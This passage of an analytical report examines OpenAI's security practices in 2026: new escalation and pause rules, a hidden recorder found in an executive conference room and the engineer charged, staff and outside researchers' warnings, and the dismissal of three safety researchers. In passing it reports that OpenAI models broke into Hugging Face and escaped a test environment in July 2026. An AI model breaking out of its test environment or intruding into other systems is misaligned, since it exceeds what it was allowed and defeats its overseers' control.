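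This gave security engineers an explicit role in stopping research, which earlier descriptions of their work had not mentioned. They share that role with researchers, who may have reasons to keep an experiment running, and the wording "expected to" is weaker than an order. But the time limit favours caution, because the procedure calls for a pause if the three teams still disagree after half an hour.

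In the second document, published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs had contributed to the incident. It promised clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a training run or approve its restart. It did not publish the names or ranks of the people with that authority, so outsiders cannot tell whether the head of security is among them. OpenAI also said it had redirected staff to security, safety and alignment. The reassigned production engineers were part of this effort.

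OpenAI gave inconsistent reasons for these measures. On 18 August it told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to both the incident and the abilities of its upcoming Astra model. On 7 August it had determined that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, and the framework required OpenAI to pause development at that point.

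The intrusion and Astra probably both led to the stricter controls, but the intrusion came first. When OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July, more than two weeks before the decision about Astra, it was already imposing strict controls on its infrastructure and accepting slower research as a result. Astra better explains the later requirements, especially the strictest ones, which OpenAI applied to Astra and to all work involving hacking.

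### The recording device in the conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

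OpenAI reported the device to the FBI. On 9 October, federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi citizen who had worked there since July 2025. The case became public four days later, when the court unsealed the complaint. In 2023, the company did not report the theft from its forum to any law enforcement agency. Its policy may have changed since then, but the cases also differ, because in 2026 OpenAI had a physical device and soon suspected a particular employee.

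Prosecutors charged the engineer only with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, not with espionage or the theft of trade secrets. They allege that the engineer entered a room without authority and hid the recorder there, and that executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, so the case relies partly on other evidence. Footage from elsewhere in the office showed the engineer near the room about six times in September, according to the complaint as described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The complaint also alleges that the engineer looked up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars, and left a second recorder in a bag elsewhere in the building. After finding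 the first device, OpenAI put a camera in the room. The FBI says the camera filmed the engineer coming in and checking behind the television.

The camera is the only change to OpenAI's security that these accounts link to the discovery. OpenAI was already advertising for insider-threat engineers in September, so the case did not prompt that recruitment. If the allegations are true, the fingerprint scanners and closer vetting reported in 2025 did not keep an unauthorized employee out of one of the company's most sensitive rooms. OpenAI found the recorder within about two days, though none of the accounts explains why its staff looked behind the television.

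OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had "no indications" that this person had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement covered only what OpenAI knew in mid-October, while the FBI was still investigating. It also did not mention conversations, which the recorder could capture. It is unclear from public accounts whether anyone listened to a recording.

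The complaint also does not explain what the engineer might have wanted to do with one. Prosecutors later said the engineer had planned to fly to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). They said the Saudi government had at first paid for the tickets of the engineer's wife and child, and that a member of the Saudi military had rebooked the tickets after a cancellation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The defence lawyer replied that the member of the military was a relative by marriage and that the wife had left because of a visa problem.

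The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November, and the court set the next hearing for 17 November. The charge carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

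## What employees and outside researchers reported, and how OpenAI replied

The recording device did not surprise some former OpenAI employees, according to the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Some staff had complained about the company's security since before ChatGPT. Most who later spoke to reporters did so anonymously, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future models, gave his account under his own name.

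### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. In June 2024, about two months after OpenAI fired him, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had first shown the memo to colleagues and a few executives, then sent it to some board members after a serious security incident. He said executives were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning.

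Aschenbrenner said OpenAI fired him over a leak. He had sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for AGI and asked for comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing drafts this way was normal at the company. He also said OpenAI told him it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated his concerns, but that they had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

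The detailed account comes from Aschenbrenner, who has an obvious interest in it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, introduced it as true "at least according to Leopold". Aschenbrenner says he sent a document outside the company, so the dispute is about whether the document was confidential and whether the memo counted against him. Proof of a leak would not settle the second point, because a company with a valid reason to fire someone may be more willing to use it if that employee has annoyed the executives.

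The timing is also puzzling. The Times linked the memo to the 2023 forum breach, but OpenAI said it had told the board about that breach before Aschenbrenner joined. He may have meant another incident that OpenAI never disclosed, or one side may have the dates wrong.

### Code, documents and internal tools

Reuters published the most detailed outside account of OpenAI's internal security in November 2026. Its five unnamed sources said that employees had raised concerns with senior executives and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Knight had been building the department for about two years by then. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn sensitive details about the technology fairly easily.

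The five said OpenAI stored most of its code in a monorepo. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Engineers like monorepos because they can find and reuse each other's code without asking. OpenAI's monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may once have deterred some attackers. AI agents can now search that much material, so the arrangement is more dangerous in 2026 than it was in 2021.

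OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all of its code and has neither the model weights nor other critical details of its models. By this account, access to the monorepo alone would not let a programmer copy ChatGPT. But the reply does not rebut the complaint that employees could read about projects they had no part in, and a competitor could learn a good deal from those projects without the weights.

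The five people also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on the code-sharing service GitHub and the workplace messaging service Slack. Some employees worried that a determined intruder could find crucial information there. The worry was realistic, since the hacker in 2023 had taken employees' discussions rather than model files. OpenAI said it had since restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five agreed. That person's confirmation is better evidence than the company's word alone, because Reuters had consulted them about the company's failings.

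Three people said researchers changed internal tools used to test AI systems, and that the changes did not always go through regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI received internal security alerts since before ChatGPT, Reuters reveals* (2026). OpenAI said it now carries out such reviews regularly, but that statement does not specify when it started. The complaint became more significant after models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, though nobody quoted in these accounts attributed the escape to a missing review.

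Reuters also found, in the court filings about the recording device, prosecutors' allegation that the engineer used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to work out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The allegation bears on how much an employee could look up, because a good internal search tool would also help a spy find information faster. Radar Digital points out that nobody has shown that the practices Reuters described caused the incident.

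### Warnings about model testing

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the July incident. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests meant to measure the models' abilities and secure them. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security procedures, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shortened reprint of the Times article.

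OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. This wording comes from an AI-generated summary accompanying The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which may omit details. As summarized, the reply does not address the emails. OpenAI had already conceded in August that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the July incident, which makes the employees' account more credible. But the oversight they wanted might not have stopped the models from escaping.

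The Times also spoke to independent security researchers, whose number the reprint does not give. They had recently found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and other flaws that would have exposed the company's code and users' ChatGPT conversations. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI said it acted promptly, which contradicts their account unless it meant after it accepted that the bugs were real. Companies with bug bounties receive many worthless reports, so a slow or dismissive first answer is common, but it is still a serious failure when the bug exposes private conversations. The higher payments OpenAI announced in November do not help if the person reading a report sets it aside.

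### What unnamed sources can establish

The Times saw the employees' messages, so its account of their warnings does not depend on anyone's memory. The Reuters account relies more on memory. Its five sources are much stronger evidence than one would be, but they may have worked together, heard the same stories or left for similar reasons. Employees who were satisfied with the security also had little reason to call a reporter.

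Their testimony is strongest on points that OpenAI had the chance to dispute and did not. OpenAI disputed how much the monorepo contained but not that it existed, and it answered the complaint about reviews by describing what it does now. The testimony is weaker on motives, because an employee can accurately report that executives turned down a request and still be wrong about why, especially if the executives knew about costs or other defences that the employee didn't.

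Unnamed sources also can't show how common a problem was. Nobody outside the company knows how many warnings employees gave or how many led to fixes, and reporters are less likely to cover the ones that did. The testimony shows that the open monorepo would have made theft easier than it needed to be, but it doesn't establish that anyone stole code because of it.

These people may have had good reasons to stay anonymous, so their anonymity alone is not a reason to disbelieve them. The two employees in the Times story did not have permission to speak publicly, and two days after it appeared, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers over their handling of sensitive information.

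### Whether speed came before security

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X under his own name that competition among AI leaders is so intense that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In his view, they prioritize speed even when the danger comes from America's most powerful rivals.

DePue's argument is plausible as an account of incentives. A company in a race has a strong reason to guard its secrets, since a thief can wipe out its lead, but executives under pressure can easily give too little weight to that risk. Delaying a launch does certain and immediate harm, while a theft may never happen or may go unnoticed for years. However, the argument concerns AI leaders in general and is not evidence about any particular decision at OpenAI.

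OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company was among the most targeted organizations in the world and therefore invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states. She said the company's recent actions showed the security program "doing its job". She did not give a security budget, and even a large one would not refute DePue, because a company can employ many security engineers and still overrule them whenever they might delay a launch.

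OpenAI's choices when speed and security conflicted are a better test. It put its schedule first when the two employees asked for closer monitoring. In August 2026 it put security first, pausing some training and moving production engineers to security work, but by then its models had broken into another company, and its own rules required a pause because of Astra's hacking ability. The tighter access rules of 2025 are some evidence that OpenAI would put security first without such pressure, since they probably slowed researchers down and OpenAI said that no breach had prompted them.

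The evidence supports a narrower claim than DePue's. OpenAI was willing to slow down once a danger was hard to ignore, but in the one case supported by documents, it was unwilling to do so when its employees warned it. For the years before ChatGPT, the only evidence is unnamed people's recollection that management had other priorities.

Tighter controls also have drawbacks. Reuters' sources said the controls could take up engineers' time, slow the work and complicate the stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). The companies' fairly open research practices also help them recruit staff and encourage creative work. A researcher who can't see a neighbouring project may repeat its mistakes or fail to notice that it is dangerous.

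### The three dismissals of October 2026

Rules about confidential information can also discourage employees from raising concerns. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (summarized in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

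OpenAI said its investigation confirmed that three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific examples.

The researchers answered a week later in an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the company's norms at the time. Their cases differ considerably.

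Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the July incident. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The letter also says that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it.

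Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice trouble. According to the letter, Balesni discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked with managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

In Wang's case, which did not involve outside groups, she said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared unlabeled in her own inbox. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. If that is right, OpenAI's access controls were partly at fault, because she had kept a permission she no longer needed, the kind OpenAI had promised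 in August to reduce.

The three also denied leaking information about Astra to The Information. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo too, but said OpenAI never raised it with them.

OpenAI disputed their account on 9 October. It said the dismissals were for a "breach of trust" and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI told Forlini that the three had clearly violated its information policies, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the July incident. This explanation is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in the meeting.

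OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential information or risking a lawsuit. The researchers have described only the conduct they know or believe the company objected to. Their account is more specific than OpenAI's and would be easier to disprove, which counts somewhat in its favour, but outsiders have not seen the documents the researchers shared or the rules in force at the time.

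The security organization's role is also unclear. Korbak said the head of safety told him he was no longer trusted, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Neither side has said publicly who ran the investigation.

Critics of the monorepo said too many people could see sensitive work, while the dismissed researchers feared that staff would become too frightened to discuss it with outside experts. OpenAI could address both concerns by restricting access to code and giving employees a clear, approved way to share safety information. Korbak and colleagues made a similar request, for written rules on how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Without such rules, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."
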